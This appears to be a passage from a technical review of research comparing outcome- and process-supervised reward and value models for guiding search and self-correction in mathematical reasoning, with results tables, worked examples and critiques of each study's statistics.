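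Neither task is hard any more. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vote over eight samples from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model solved 96.7% of GSM8K. At least one of the eight samples was right on 98.1% of problems, so a perfect scorer could add only 1.4 points. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained for the task that solved 98.9% of four-number Countdown puzzles, a version of Game of 24 in which the target varies. The 2023 experiments are still useful for comparing scorers.

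### How narrow the search should be

The beam size has a large effect on the result. These are the figures for Llama2-7B on GSM8K with 100 candidates:

| Beam size | Final candidates with the right answer | Accuracy of the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (best-of-100) | 32.9% | 71.9% |
| 50 | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| 25 | 68.9% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 67.9% | 71.0% |
| 5 | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| 1 | 67.1% | 67.8% |

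With a beam of 10 or less, guided search did worse than choosing among 100 complete solutions. This seems to be because the candidates become more alike as the beam narrows from 50 to 1, while the share of right answers (middle column) hardly changes. With a beam of 1, all 100 final candidates are identical except for the last step, so they tend to be all right or all wrong, and choosing among them can't correct an early mistake. A wider beam keeps several lines of reasoning until they reach answers that the value model can score.

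This may also explain why, in the early experiment by Uesato and colleagues, choosing after each step did slightly worse than choosing among complete solutions. When they used a step-trained model to generate training data, they continued only from the best of 96 candidate steps. If they did the same in the early experiment, their result agrees with the bottom row of the table.

Yu and colleagues reported the best beam size for each K, and they seem to have picked it from the test results. Choosing the best of five or more settings slightly inflates guided search's results relative to best-of-N, which has no such setting to tune. The choice hardly matters with 20 candidates on GSM8K, where beams of 4, 5 and 10 all gave about 69%, but with 100 candidates, whether guidance helps at all depends on the beam size.

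With 20 candidates and a beam of 1, the value model's accuracy on GSM8K was 55.9%, almost ten points below best-of-20. It was also 55.9% with 50 candidates, then 67.5% with 80. It is hard to explain why accuracy would stay the same from 20 to 50 candidates and then rise almost 12 points from 50 to 80, so a fault in those runs is at least as likely as a real weakness of value models. If the figures are sound, they show that a value model can guide search poorly when only its top-ranked candidate is kept at each step.

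### Outcome labels against step labels

To test whether value was the right thing to estimate, Yu and colleagues trained two more scorers on the same Llama2-7B solutions with the same settings, but with a label for each step. The first, PRM, learned whether each step was correct. The second, PRM-O, learned whether each step was both correct and helpful in reaching the right answer. In Game of 24, for example, the opening step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct but leaves no way to reach 24, so its label is 1 for PRM and 0 for PRM-O. A program assigned the Game of 24 labels by checking the arithmetic and listing every sequence of steps that reaches 24.

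The accuracies for Game of 24 with 20 candidates were:

| Beam size | OVM (final answers) | PRM (correct steps) | PRM-O (correct and helpful steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (best-of-20) | 65.3% | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 53.3% | 68.7% |
| 4 | 78.7% | 24.0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 9.7% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 76.7% | 6.0% | 72.7% |

In the top row, the scorers are applied only to complete solutions, and the three results are fairly close. In lower rows, the scores of partial solutions matter more, and accuracy with the model trained on correctness falls sharply. With a beam of 1 it reached 6.0%, below the 8.8% accuracy of the generator's unguided samples. A likely reason is that the generator was trained on winning games and already favoured promising moves. The correctness model scores all true equations about equally, so ranking by its scores selects among them on irrelevant differences and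 discards the generator's preference.

The close match between OVM and PRM-O is the best experimental support for the theory. PRM-O learned from labels marking which steps could still lead to a win, while OVM had to learn this from final answers, yet OVM guided the search about as well. Step labels did speed up learning, with PRM-O improving in earlier passes through the training data and OVM catching up later.

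On GSM8K, the choice of label made little difference. At their best beam sizes, OVM, PRM and PRM-O reached 69.0%, 69.6% and 71.3% with 20 candidates, and 73.8%, 72.2% and 74.9% with 100. This is mostly because the PRM and PRM-O labels matched in 98.6% of cases on GSM8K, compared with only 56.9% on Game of 24. When almost every correct step is also helpful, a scorer that recognises correct steps will guide a search as well as one that estimates value.

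GSM8K therefore can't show which of the two quantities an outcome-trained model has learned. Uesato and colleagues' earlier finding points to correctness, since their outcome-trained model's predictions matched 85% of the step labels but only 77% of the outcome labels. They suspected that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally and compare. Whether outcome training teaches a model to recognise sound steps also seems to depend on the starting model. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes verifiers trained on outcomes alone. One built on a DeepSeek-distilled model steadily improved at locating wrong steps, but one built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved rapidly at judging outcomes and then got worse at locating wrong steps later in training.

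The small lead of PRM-O on GSM8K suggests that the two kinds of information complement each other. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) supports this with newer models. Its method trains scorers on outcome-labelled solutions as well as step-labelled ones. Scorers with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters trained this way guided a beam search better than the same models trained on step labels alone. With the amount of step-labelled data fixed, increasing the outcome-labelled data from an equal amount to nine times as much improved the search substantially.

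### The cost and quality of the labels

Outcome supervision needs far fewer annotations than process supervision. On GSM8K it needed one right answer for each of the 7,473 training questions. The sampled solutions contained 3,359,750 steps. Those same answers are enough to check the last step of each solution, but process supervision also needs a label for every earlier step, so Yu and colleagues put its total at 2,619,923 annotations, about 350 times as many. In Game of 24 the ratio was only about 4 to 1 (360,914 against 90,000), because a game can have several right answers and each solution has to be checked separately.

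GPT-4 made the 2.6 million judgments that labelled the GSM8K steps, and its prompt included the correct answer. On a sample of 116 solutions, GPT-4 agreed with three master's-level students 86.3% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. That is good agreement overall, but it could hide a systematic bias. *ScalePRM* (2025) compared several ways of having a model label steps and found that a grader that could see the reference answer tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and to fault sound steps when it was wrong.

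If GPT-4 did the same, the PRM labels on GSM8K were partly outcome labels, and the near-tie with OVM is weaker evidence about pure step correctness than it seems. In the ScalePRM experiments, the resulting scorers did only slightly worse than the best alternative on a test of finding wrong steps (66.4 against 67.5), so the bias may be small. Random labelling mistakes would also hurt PRM. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately flipped some human step labels, and scorers of this type quickly lost accuracy.

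The value models' task was also easy in one respect, because each guided the generator that had produced its training solutions, on the same kind of problems. The experiments did not test transfer to another generator or to harder mathematics.

### Why step labels won on MATH

Lightman and colleagues' result seems to point the other way. On MATH, their process-supervised scorer clearly beat their outcome-supervised one at choosing among up to 1,860 complete solutions per problem. It also won on 234 questions from physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics exams that were too recent for the models to have seen. With 100 samples per question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised scorer and 61.3% for majority voting. The outcome-supervised scorer beat majority voting only on the competition mathematics questions. On calculus it got 68.9%, compared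 with 80.0% for majority voting.

Both results can hold because the two studies used their scorers differently. Lightman and colleagues never used scores to guide a search. Once a solution is complete, there is nothing left to predict, and a correct but useless step does no harm. Their labellers could mark a step as neutral if it was correct but made no progress. Helpfulness mattered little in that setting, since accuracy was 78.2% when neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% when they counted as bad. Roughly the same distinction separates PRM from PRM-O, which differed by 67 points in the narrowest Game of 24 search.

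The different jobs don't explain everything, though, because Yu and colleagues also compared scorers on complete GSM8K solutions and found no clear winner. The outcome-trained model was slightly behind PRM with 20 candidates (65.5% against 66.4%) and slightly ahead with 100 (71.9% against 70.8%). Problem difficulty probably matters here. Lightman and colleagues note that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so another "wrong" label adds very little information, whereas a step label shows where the solution went wrong. GSM8K solutions have four or five steps, and a third or more of the solutions are right, so outcome labels are more informative.

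The amount of supervision matters too. In Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiment, where a large scorer supplied the labels, process supervision beat outcome supervision at every dataset size from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. But a scorer trained on a few step-labelled solutions did about as well as one trained on many outcome-labelled ones. Lightman and colleagues suggest this is why Uesato and colleagues, with only 1,560 step-labelled solutions, found the two methods nearly equal.

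In 2025, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison, using the same base model for both kinds of scorer and training on the step labels released by Lightman and colleagues. On GSM8K and MATH, process supervision again did better at choosing among complete solutions, and the outcome-trained scorer built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse than majority voting. On multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and medicine, the two kinds of scorer performed equally well. Process supervision had lost some of its advantages there because the solutions were longer and a language model had supplied the step labels.

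Human step labels have their own bias. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, so only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, yet 73% of the labelled steps were correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that this surplus of positive labels trains scorers to give too much credit to steps that merely look plausible. PRM failed in Game of 24 for a different reason. Its labels were accurate, but they measured the wrong thing for a search.

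### Right answers from wrong steps

Almost all of these comparisons count a solution as a success if its final answer is right, which favours outcome-trained scorers whenever wrong steps lead to right answers. In a GSM8K example from Uesato and colleagues, a character uses six face masks a day, and the problem asks how many the character uses every two days. The model's solution includes the false step "there are 2 days in a day", but it still multiplies 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

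Yu and colleagues call such cases shortcuts and found them in Game of 24 as well. A solution could include 13 − 9 = 5 as an intermediate step and still finish with (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, and the program would accept it because it checks only the last equation. Suppose that on 5 of 100 problems, every sampled solution with a right answer contains a wrong step. A scorer that predicts only whether the answer is right could then score up to 5 percentage points higher than one that detects and penalizes every wrong step.

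They give this as the reason the outcome-trained model did best at choosing among complete Game of 24 solutions, but the differences are too small to confirm it. With 100 candidates, the model solved 95.3% of the games, against 93.3% for both step-trained models, a difference of two games. With 20 candidates, its lead over PRM was 5 percentage points, about as large as the spread between runs.

Shortcuts also affect training, because an answer key marks them as correct. Lightman and colleagues measured this by training scorers on the same solutions with two kinds of outcome label. One kind came from the answer key, and the other came from their large scorer, which marked a solution as right only if every step passed. Scorers trained on the second kind were noticeably better, even though the test counted only final answers. Training on labels for individual steps worked better still, so shortcuts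 account for only part of the gap between outcome and process supervision on MATH.

On easy problems, an outcome-trained scorer can even reduce the share of right answers reached through wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues had people check solutions with right answers. The checkers found a wrong step in 11.4% of the solutions selected by majority voting, 4.4% of those selected by an outcome-trained scorer, and 3.5% of those selected by a process-trained scorer. The difference between the two scorers is well within the disagreement between raters. Uesato and colleagues caution that these results may depend on how rarely wrong steps lead to right answers in the dataset.

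Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had people read solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter model had reached the correct answer. The share with flawed reasoning rose with difficulty, from GSM8K to competition problems. They then trained scorers on three kinds of step label and gave each scorer two tests. The first was the usual test of picking one of eight complete solutions, with results averaged over seven benchmarks. The second was ProcessBench, in which a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if the scorer does well on both flawed and flawless solutions.

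| Source of the step labels | Accuracy, best of 8 | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Success of sampled continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgment | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three scorers rank in opposite order at picking right answers and at finding errors. The one trained on labels from sampled continuations, which estimate value, was the best at picking right answers and the worst at finding errors. The accuracies are only a point apart, however, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. The human labels also covered fewer solutions and different problems, though the first two rows share the same solutions and show the same reversal. Two 72-billion-parameter scorers, one outcome-type and one step-trained, were nearly equal in the best-of-8 test, which counts only final answers (68.9% and 69.3%), but scored 38.9 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

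Researchers disagree about how to count solutions that reach the right answer but contain at least one wrong step. ProcessBench contains 521 of them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues consider these solutions flawed and think a good scorer should reject them. A scorer trained on human labels caught 38% of them on average, and one trained on the Math-Shepherd data caught 4%. Lee and colleagues selected cases by the same definition but treated them as solutions that recover from an earlier mistake, which a good scorer should accept. By that standard, the step-trained scorers did poorly and the outcome-trained ones did better. The outcome-trained scorers' performance dropped when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so these scorers were not just recognising the answer.

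A solution that corrects an earlier mistake should be judged differently from one that reaches the right answer by luck. ProcessBench labels only the first wrong step, so neither count separates the two cases.

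## Later search experiments: noisy values and over-optimised scores

The 2023 search experiments tested the value model's scores indirectly, by measuring how often a guided search ended in a right answer. A more direct test is to have the generator finish a partial solution hundreds of times and compare its success rate with the score. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a trained value network in *VinePPO* and found that its scores matched the success rates poorly.

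### Ranking five next steps

The network was part of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains a generator on its own solutions. PPO trains this value network alongside the generator to estimate how much each step changed the chance of success. The network has the same basic design and training target as the outcome-supervised value model.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used DeepSeekMath 7B to generate solutions to MATH problems, sampling five possible next steps from the same point. They estimated each step's true value from 256 completions and checked whether the value network scored the best step highest. For most of training, the network did about as well as guessing, which would succeed 20% of the time, and it improved only slightly. Their alternative, VinePPO, replaces the network with an average over a few fresh completions of each prefix (nine by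 default). It identified the best step far more reliably.

The network looked better on other measures. Its scores came within 0.05 of the true value up to 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for fresh completions, and they explained 70–90% of the variance in the values. A network can do this and still rank next steps badly, because most steps in these solutions hardly changed the chance of success. Much of the variance is probably between easy and hard problems, and explaining it doesn't help choose between two continuations of the same problem. The 0.05 test is also easiest to pass when success or failure is nearly certain. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from nine completions always fails, because the closest it can get is 4/9 or 5/9.

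The result doesn't transfer directly to the 2023 value model. PPO's network has to follow a generator that changes throughout training, while Yu, Gao and Wang trained the 2023 model on 100 solutions per problem from one fixed generator. Near-ties among the five steps would also make the ranking test harsh, but ranking by fresh completions worked well despite the same ties. The PPO network's errors grew towards the end of solutions, which Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute to memorised openings and more varied later steps.

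### Noise in the labels

Value estimates from fresh completions are noisy too. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied verifiers that learn from such estimates, with eight completions per step. At a true value of 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of 0.18. No other unbiased estimate based on the same eight results has a lower variance, so any improvement needs more information.

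They take that information from the next step, whose completions the training set already contains. A step's value is the average of the values that can follow it, so a weighted mix of the two estimates is still right on average:

$$\hat V = c\,\hat V_n + (1-c)\,\hat V_{n+1}$$

Suppose the current value is 0.5 and the next step moves it to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The current estimate has a variance of 0.031, and the next step's estimate has a variance of 0.040 because it also varies with which step the generator took. With c = 0.56, the mix has a variance of 0.018, about the same as an estimate from 14 completions. If the next step instead moves the value to 0.1 or 0.9, the best mix is only as precise as an estimate from nine or ten completions. In practice nobody knows how widely the next values spread, so Sun and colleagues estimate the spread from the verifier's output and assume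 it is Gaussian.

The gains were small. When a verifier built on DeepSeekMath 7B chose among 32 solutions to MATH problems, the method raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8%. It made no difference for a verifier built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which stayed at 29.0%. Choosing with an answer key would have given 40.4%. In beam search, the gains on MATH were 0.8 and 1.4 points. Building the verifier on Qwen instead of DeepSeekMath helped far more than cleaning the labels.

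Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, reduce label noise without generating extra completions. They label each token with the success rate of the sampled solutions that share the same text up to and including that token.

These labels are the same shares that minimise the loss in the 2023 derivation. For a fixed set of solutions and squared error, replacing each outcome label with the average for its prefix changes the total loss only by a constant. The same predictions are therefore optimal for both kinds of label, and the averaged labels can help only by making training steadier, since the updates from small batches are more consistent. The averaged labels differ from outcome labels only where solutions share a prefix.

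On GSM8K, the new labels reduced the typical error of the value estimates from 0.281 to 0.258 for one Mistral model and from 0.247 to 0.241 for another. The reference values came from 256 solutions per problem, so for text that occurs in only one of them the "true" value is just that solution's outcome, and part of the remaining error is unavoidable. Beam search with 40 candidates gained 0.7 to 1.0 points on GSM8K. The gains on MATH were larger:

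| Method on MATH | Mistral 7B (MetaMath) | Llama 3 8B (MetaMath) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 256 | 35.1% | 42.4% |
| Beam search, outcome labels | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Beam search, averaged labels | 39.3% | 45.0% |

With 500 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. For Llama 3, search with ordinary outcome labels only matched a plain vote, although the vote used about six times as much computation.

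### How more search can lower accuracy

A search favours overestimated candidates, and a larger pool contains more of them, so beyond some point a higher score can mean a worse real result. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Cobbe and colleagues probably encountered it when they sampled more than 400 solutions per problem.

Suppose 30% of the steps a generator proposes are good, with a true value of 0.8, and 69% are poor, with a true value of 0.2. The scoring model rates both kinds correctly. The last 1% are traps, which can't lead to a right answer but score 0.9. The search takes the step with the highest score.

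| Candidates | Chance that none is a trap | True value of the chosen step, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.29 |

The scoring model scores 99 steps in 100 correctly, yet choosing among 100 candidates is worse than taking the first one. The risk accumulates across rounds of search, so choosing among 20 candidates at each of five steps carries the same 63% chance of falling into a trap as choosing among 100 at a single step. Keeping four candidates instead of one nearly removes this risk if traps occur independently, because four traps would have to appear in the same round. It helps much less if the scoring model overrates a whole group of similar steps.

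Yu, Li and Wang (2025), two of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, found a related pattern in their own method. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, they compared guided search with plain repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, measuring coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. Guided search was well ahead when each method returned a single solution. When each returned 32, it was about 10 points behind on GSM8K and 20 behind on MATH, even though it had generated eight candidates at every step for each solution it kept.

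Guidance failed most on the problems where it would have been most useful. The figures below show how far search with an outcome-supervised value model was ahead of repeated sampling, or behind it, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator:

| MATH problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | +23.0 points | −6.0 points |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level 5, with none in training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

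In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the generator had at some stage proposed a step that could still lead to a right answer, but the value model ranked every such step too low to be kept. Coverage overstates how well repeated sampling works in practice, because a real system must still pick one of the 32 solutions, but it shows how much a search can lose before that choice.

Yu, Li and Wang then tried relying less on the scores. Sampling the steps to keep, with better odds for higher scores, preserved a workable step more often in every setting, by up to 12 points. They also tried finishing each candidate once and having the same value model score the finished solution. This worked better than scoring the partial solution, so the model was evidently better at judging answers than at predicting them. Their follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), trained value models to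 also estimate the uncertainty of their scores, and used those estimates when choosing which candidates to keep. Coverage on GSM8K with 16 solutions rose from 85.8% to 90.5%.

### A theory of the failure and a remedy

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, put a lower bound on the risk. They call a partial solution viable if it can still reach the right answer. Suppose a search keeps only the top-scoring candidate, and each score equals the true value plus a limited bias and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With N₊ viable candidates and N₋ dead ends, the chance of choosing a dead end is at least

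$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_+}\left[\,1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_-}\right]$$

for any cutoff λ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end before the noise. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate gets a lucky score, and the second is the chance that at least one dead end does.

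With 2 viable candidates, 18 dead ends and a lead equal to one standard deviation of noise, even the best cutoff gives a risk of at least 34%. If the odds were the same at five successive steps, the search would stay on a viable path at most one time in eight. A weak generator increases the risk because it proposes fewer viable steps and more dead ends. This model fits Game of 24, where some positions cannot be won, better than ordinary text, where a language model can sometimes detect and correct a mistake.

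Their remedy changes which candidates survive and leaves the scoring model alone. If the scoring model overrates one partial solution, it probably overrates similar ones too. The method, called maximin search, therefore adds up the scores of the set it might keep and subtracts a penalty for similarity:

$$\sum_{i} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

Both sums run over the candidates in the set. K_ij is the similarity of candidates i and j, from 0 to 1, and B reflects how large the scoring errors might be. With B = 0.3, two near-identical candidates with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 have a penalty of 0.60 and a total of 1.19. Two unrelated candidates with scores of 0.90 and 0.75 have a penalty of 0.42 and a total of 1.23, so the method keeps the more varied pair.

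Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small generators and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. These are the accuracies on 500 MATH problems:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 paths | 64 paths | Phi-3.5-mini, 16 paths | 64 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 75.2% | 76.8% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary guided search | 72.4% | 76.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Maximin search | 76.8% | 78.8% | 63.8% | 70.2% |

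Ordinary guided search was no better than best-of-N in three of the four columns, which agrees with the theory. But its accuracy rose when the number of paths increased from 16 to 64, as it did on the three other benchmarks, so these runs never reached the point where more search lowers accuracy. Maximin search had the best or joint best result in 14 of 16 settings. The headline improvement of 17–35% over ordinary search is relative, and it comes mostly from two competition sets of 30 problems each, where solving one more problem can produce a large percentage gain.

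A further test on 100 problems added random noise to the scores. At a standard deviation of 1, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. At a standard deviation of 3, maximin search lost only 5.4%, which suggests that its success depends more on varied candidates than on precise scores. These losses are approximate, since the paper gives the noise-free accuracy of ordinary search as 76% in one place and 71% in another.

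### Value-guided search inside training

A search that is too slow or unreliable for everyday use might still produce good training data. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search*, tested this with APIVIS, which builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the generator writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the solutions that scored above the group average more likely. If the solutions all fail or all succeed, the generator learns nothing from that problem.

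In APIVIS, the generator writes three of the six solutions in each group normally and three with the help of search. At set points in a searched solution:

1. The generator proposes several next chunks of reasoning, and each gets a random bonus, which varies the choice.
2. The search extends the chunks further, scores the results with a value model and averages those scores back to the chunk they came from.
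3. After each round, the search drops the lower-scoring half and spends the remaining budget on the rest.
4. The winning chunk and its best continuation join the solution, and normal writing resumes.

The value model stays frozen throughout. A second training objective trains the generator to imitate chunks found by search that raised the estimated value, even in solutions that reached a wrong answer.

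Liu and colleagues then tested the trained generators without search, averaging accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| GRPO | 25.3% | 36.8% |
| APIVIS | 27.8% | 40.0% |

Two other search-based methods did slightly worse than GRPO on the 4B model, so search alone was not enough. In a breakdown of the 4B result, replacing an older tree search with the new rule added 3.0 points, and the imitation objective added 0.7.

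The value model's contribution is less clear. After training, Liu and colleagues compared its ranking of candidate chunks with the true ranking on 35 problems. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one, was 0.24 for the smaller generator. For the larger generator it was 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the top-scoring chunk was no better than average. One explanation is that the frozen model guided the search well early on but became outdated as the generator improved. Over the whole of training, searched solutions still had a success rate 5 to 6 percentage points higher than direct ones.

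They also proved that search with exact values can't lower the expected success rate. If each value may be off by up to ε and the search intervenes K times, the guarantee weakens by 2Kε. With ten interventions and errors of up to 0.05, it weakens by 1, so the theorem no longer rules out any success rate. Raising the limit from 10 searched chunks to 20 brought no further gain.

Each configuration had only one training run, so the gains could partly reflect luck. The methods trained for the same number of steps, but APIVIS took about three times as long as GRPO on the 4B model, and GRPO might have closed some of the gap with equal training time. The imitation objective also risks over-optimisation. In one check, all six solutions failed for 31 of 64 problems, yet the generator would still have learned from more than 10,000 tokens in those failed solutions because the value model scored them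 highly.

### What is left of the 2023 claim

Yu, Gao and Wang claimed that value is the right score for guiding a search and that final-answer labels are enough to learn it. The best support from newer models comes from *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025). They worked with DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, whose solutions run to thousands of tokens and have no clear steps. They cut solutions at random points, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish them, and trained a value model of the same size on whether each of 2.5 million completions reached the correct answer.

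Their search uses the scores sparingly. It consults the value model once every 4,096 tokens, keeps half the candidates each time and ends with a vote weighted by the scores. With 256 candidates, average accuracy on four high-school competitions was:

| Method, 1.5B generator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Search guided by the value model, then weighted vote | 45.7% |
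| The same search with Math-Shepherd's 7B model | 41.6% |
| The same search with a 7B model trained on judged steps | 40.2% |

Outcome labels performed well here, although the two larger scoring models had not been trained on such long solutions. As in 2023, less than half of the gain over voting came from guidance, and the rest came from using the scores to make the final choice.

The same value model also guided larger generators, providing evidence on transfer that the 2023 experiments lacked. Search beat majority voting by 5.9 points with a 7B generator but by only 1.4 points with a 14B generator, and on one of the four competitions the 14B generator scored 7 points lower with search. The candidate budgets differed, so generator size may not be the only reason for the smaller gain. Still, a value model trained on a 1.5B model's completions should underrate paths that only a stronger model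 can finish.

On easier problems, guidance mainly saves computation. *LiteSearch* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained a value network on final answers alone and stopped the search as soon as a solution scored well. With Mixtral-8×7B on GSM8K, it reached 82.3% using 550 tokens per problem, while a weighted vote over 20 solutions reached 84.3% using 2,630 tokens. Scores were least reliable for the first steps, so LiteSearch blends them with the score of the generator's default solution.

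The later experiments therefore support the claim that final answers are enough to train a useful value model more than they support using that model to steer every step. Its scores are too noisy to justify discarding nearly everything except the top candidate, especially on problems harder than those in its training data.

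## Self-correction experiments with the verifier swapped and the refiner held fixed

A system that revises its own answer has a single solution and must decide whether to keep it, whereas a guided search that misjudges one candidate usually has others to choose from. Zhang and colleagues studied this decision by training one refiner and pairing it in turn with three verifiers: a trained copy of the small model, GPT-4, and the answer key. The refiner stayed the same, so differences in final accuracy come from the verifiers' verdicts.

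### Training a small model to revise

The two small models were Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-chat and Google's Gemma-7B-it. Zhang and colleagues wanted to train each one without any text from a larger model, so each had to write its own training data. Small models are bad at finding errors in their own solutions, but do better when they can compare a wrong solution with a correct one.

In the problem used in one of the prompts, Betty needs $100 for a wallet and has half of it. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The wrong solution adds 15 and 30, subtracts the total from 100 and answers $55, omitting the $50 Betty already had. The missing $50 is easy to spot with the correct solution, which answers $5, alongside.

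The method, called SCORE, has five steps:

1. The model writes ten solutions to each training question, and a program marks them by their final answers.
2. The model critiques each wrong solution with a right solution to the same question in view. It must copy every step, comment on it and end with the right answer.
3. A program discards critiques that skip a comment, miscopy a step or end with the wrong answer.
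4. The model revises the wrong solution using each remaining critique. The critique survives only if the revision reaches the right answer.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the critique and the revision in one pass, from the question and the wrong solution alone. The critique now stops at the first error.

On GSM8K, the filters kept only 14,499 of 56,843 critiques for LLaMA and 4,623 of 52,669 for Gemma. The fourth step is a weaker test than it looks because the critique ends with the right answer, which the model could copy.

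Zhang and colleagues also give a short argument for the hint. Let s⁻ be a wrong solution to question q, s⁺ a right one, z a critique, and M the model's probabilities. The most useful critique is one that the model is likely to write and that is then likely to lead it to s⁺, so it maximises the product of those two probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

$$M(z \mid q, s^-, s^+) = \frac{M(z \mid q, s^-)\; M(s^+ \mid q, s^-, z)}{M(s^+ \mid q, s^-)}$$

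The denominator doesn't depend on z, so the critique that is most likely given the hint is also the most useful. This assumes the model's outputs under different prompts follow from one consistent set of probabilities, which isn't guaranteed. The argument also concerns critiques that lead to the right solution, which could still misdescribe the error.

### Results with three verifiers

The small model's own verifier was a copy of the base model, trained on final-answer labels to estimate the probability that a finished solution is wrong. The refiner revised a solution only when that probability passed a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues chose to maximise accuracy on a separate development set. When GPT-4 was the verifier, it judged solutions using a prompt with a few worked examples. In every case the refiner received only the decision to revise, and it revised once.

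Training used GSM8K for mathematics and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, for everyday knowledge. The tests added three datasets that the models had not trained on: 181 of the easiest MATH problems, the science questions of QASC, and the riddles of RiddleSense. These are the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report:

| Model and test | First answer | Own verifier | GPT-4 | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
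| LLaMA, GSM8K | 37.2% | 37.5% | 41.4% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA, MATH subset | 23.8% | 23.8% | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA, CommonsenseQA | 69.7% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA, QASC | 65.9% | 65.6% | 68.1% | 78.0% |
| LLaMA, RiddleSense | 57.6% | 57.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 36.3% | 36.7% | 42.5% | 47.4% |
| Gemma, MATH subset | 27.1% | 27.1% | 39.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemma, CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 67.5% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
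| Gemma, QASC | 65.0% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemma, RiddleSense | 57.1% | 56.8% | 64.9% | 72.7% |

Averaged over the ten rows, revision raised accuracy by 0.05 points with the model's own verifier, 6.3 with GPT-4 and 13.8 with the answer key. The paper's headline gain of 14.6% with GPT-4 is relative to first-answer accuracy. For LLaMA on GSM8K, the gain is 4 problems out of 1,319 with its own verifier and about 55 with GPT-4. The MATH subset is too small for fine comparisons. LLaMA's 2.7-point gain there is only five problems, though Gemma's 12.1-point gain is 22 problems and harder to attribute to chance.

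The answer key reveals more on multiple-choice tests, because marking the first choice wrong leaves the refiner with fewer options. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random pick among the other four would correct a quarter of the errors. That alone would raise LLaMA's accuracy by about 7.6 points, nearly half of its 16.5-point gain.

Training improved the refiner. With the answer key as verifier, LLaMA reached 39.7% on GSM8K when prompted to revise and 46.0% after SCORE training. These gains almost disappeared with the model's own verifier. Zhang and colleagues tried four versions of the LLaMA refiner on their development set, where 39.4% of first answers were correct. Accuracy after revision ranged from 43.6% to 49.5% with the answer key, but only from 39.4% to 40.2% with the model's own verifier. Extra training data for the refiner also helped only when the verifier was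 GPT-4 or the answer key.

### Deriving the gain from revision

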